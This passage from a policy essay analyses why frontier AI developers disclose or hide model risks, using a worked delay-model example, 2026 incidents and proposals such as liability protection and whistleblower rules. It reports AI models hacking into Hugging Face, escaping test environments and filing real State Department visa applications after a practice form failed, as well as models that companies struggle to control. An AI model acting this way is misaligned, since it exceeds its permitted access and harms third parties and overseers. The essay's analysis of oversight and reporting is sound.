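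The high-risk company gains nothing by staying silent, so even a small fine for silence would make it publish too. Economists call this unravelling.

### Where the result fails

Companies may disclose even unfavorable information if buyers or regulators would take silence as a sign of something worse. This process, called unravelling, requires disclosure to be free and antifraud laws to be strong enough to keep disclosures truthful, according to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. Frontier AI often meets neither condition.

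If nobody can check the results, all three companies can claim low risk. Officials then learn nothing from the claims and delay all three by five weeks. Claims that a model has no hidden goals are close to this case, since testers cannot yet verify them.

Disclosure can take months of staff time or teach competitors something. Suppose this burden is as bad for a company as a three-week delay. The low-risk company still publishes, because its one-week delay plus three is better than five. For the medium-risk company, publishing would be as bad as a nine-week delay, which is worse than the eight weeks it would get if officials mistook it for the high-risk company. It therefore stays silent, and officials can no longer tell it apart from the high-risk company.

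Officials can also discourage reporting by penalizing companies that disclose a risk. Suppose publishing again carries no burden, but officials add four weeks to the wait for any company that reports a medium or high risk, perhaps because a written report puts them under pressure to look tough. The medium-risk company then waits ten weeks if it reports and seven if it doesn't, so it stays silent. The high-risk company also stays silent and waits seven weeks, one fewer than its risk warrants.

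Companies have the strongest incentive to stay silent if officials act only on reports. A company that publishes nothing then faces no delay, so even the low-risk company has no reason to publish. The June order came close to this, because officials restricted the models of a company that somebody had reported, and they reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. Two weeks later they made a request to OpenAI even though there was no known bypass, so staying silent looked less likely to protect a company from delay.

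| Conditions | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can check claims, and publishing is free | Publishes: 1 week | Publishes: 6 | Gains nothing by silence: 8 |
| Nobody can check claims | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 3 weeks | Publishes: 1 + 3 = 4 | Silent: 7 | Silent: 7 |
| Reporting a medium or high risk adds 4 weeks | Publishes: 1 | Silent: 7 | Silent: 7 |
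| Officials act only on reports | Silent: 0 | Silent: 0 | Silent: 0 |

The example also assumes that companies know what officials want to hear. Unravelling can't start if no company knows which results count as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a firm may do best to say nothing if it can't predict its audience's preferences. A high score on a hacking test, for example, might please investors and alarm the Commerce Department. On 26 June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a Mythos-class model approved.

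### What companies did after June

The day after the order, according to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might keep more models in-house and be less willing to talk to the government about possible vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. This is roughly what the theory predicts. In *The Shift*, the security company Recorded Future instead expected Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to keep coordinating closely with officials to avoid another surprise. Both could be right if companies share more with officials privately but disclose less to the public.

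On 30 June, Anthropic promised to share more with the government. It said it would give officials wider early access to its models, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It also said it would send them its reports on attackers before publication and set up teams to work on the government's research priorities. It offered to help write a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

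These promises are evidence against a simple chilling effect, but Anthropic made them on the day the government lifted the controls, when the company had an obvious reason to reassure officials. They also let Anthropic decide which jailbreaks are significant, and they set no deadline for reporting them.

Companies also kept publishing bad news. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face during testing, and that Anthropic and Meta had each reported models escaping from their test environments. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would initially get access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

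Some of this openness may have been unavoidable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that outside researchers, breached companies and government evaluators also revealed recent incidents. A developer whose model has broken into another company's systems has little to gain from staying silent if the victim may report the break-in first.

Anthropic's report to the government in October is better evidence of willingness to disclose. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the department, apparently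 before anyone there had noticed.

The White House's response shows how hard it is to encourage companies to report incidents while being angry about what they report. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, called the model's actions "unauthorized and fraudulent" and said that all AI companies must now report such incidents immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalty for failing to report. The force also warned against "delayed notification". Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and reported them around 8 October, so part of the rebuke may have been about the delay. Punishing delay encourages prompt reports only if companies fare better when they report promptly.

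The following week the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents. The agency had opened its investigation in the summer, before the October report, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, notes that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. A company that reports an incident to the force is therefore telling the head of an agency that may be investigating the company.

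No study has yet measured whether companies report less than they did before June. Curi and colleagues say that companies' posts about misbehaving models had become more frequent by October, but a count of posts doesn't show what share of incidents companies report. If incidents rose tenfold and reports only tripled, that share would fall by 70%. The total number of incidents may be very large. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. An evaluator working inside a company could compare the company's internal records with what it reported before and after June.

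### Models that stay inside the company

Murphy also predicted that companies would keep more models to themselves. In August Anthropic described an internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions that it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the model's risks than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

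By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to control them in tests. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

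This looks like the outcome Murphy predicted, but the reported reason is different. Mills' sources talked about models that people cannot control, and the published account does not mention fear of another order like the one in June. A company could have both reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

Unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to check. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 because they could use the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can test Model 2 the same way unless the company gives them access, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic chose to describe it. The government's voluntary review is designed for models approaching release, so a model with no release date may never be reviewed. METR's access at Anthropic is the main exception to these limits on outside checking.

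Anthropic is right that internal models can do harm. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. A government that restricts only what companies sell could lead them to keep their strongest models out of public view without making those models safe.

### Making reports safer and silence riskier

The most direct remedy is to protect companies that report in good faith. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. In the example of the three companies, protection should remove the extra four weeks that officials add for reporting a danger, but keep the six or eight weeks that the risk justifies. Removing those weeks too would reward honesty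 by letting a dangerous model out early. Protection could shield companies from fines based on a prompt and complete report, while leaving officials free to restrict the model.

Companies would also report more if the law required it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California officials cited by GovAI said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could create a reporting system. He blames the recent failures on badly built test environments, which he says long-standing security standards would have prevented. If he is right, detailed reports would be especially useful, because other companies could fix the same mistakes.

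However, a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Suppose a company has not tested its model, and officials give untested models the average delay of five weeks. If the company must publish the result of any test, testing could lead to a delay of one, six or eight weeks, which also averages five. The company would also have to pay for the test, so it has little reason to run one. A duty to disclose therefore works better when combined with a duty to test.

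Whistleblower rules make it riskier for a company to hide a danger. Suppose officials still add four weeks for reporting a danger, but impose 16 weeks on a company they catch hiding one. The medium-risk company expects ten weeks if it reports. If it stays silent, it expects seven weeks, or 16 if an employee exposes it, so reporting is better once the chance of exposure is above one in three. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they tell the authorities about a grave danger. An engineer on another team might see the same danger without the same protection. Rules that protect only reports of lawbreaking also leave out many reports about dangerous models, because staying silent about one is often legal.

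Equal treatment would help with both self-reports and reports about rivals. If officials tested every reported technique on all comparable models, a company would not single itself out by reporting its own flaw, and a company that reported a competitor's flaw would have to expect the same test on its own model. Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not include OpenAI in the first group drafting its jailbreak scale, and a standard written without a main rival is harder to apply to everyone.

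The accuser should also have to give its evidence to the government and the accused developer, including the exact prompts, the model version, the number of attempts and any results from other models. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka complained that in June Anthropic had "no formal findings to contest". Amazon had already shared its finding with Anthropic, so the missing formal findings had to come from officials. Officials should therefore have to disclose their evidence too.

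When an employee reports their own company, the documents could reveal who sent them, so officials could keep the originals and give the company only what it needs to repeat the test. Penalties should apply only to accusers who knowingly mislead, since researchers who could be fined for an honest mistake might stop reporting flaws.
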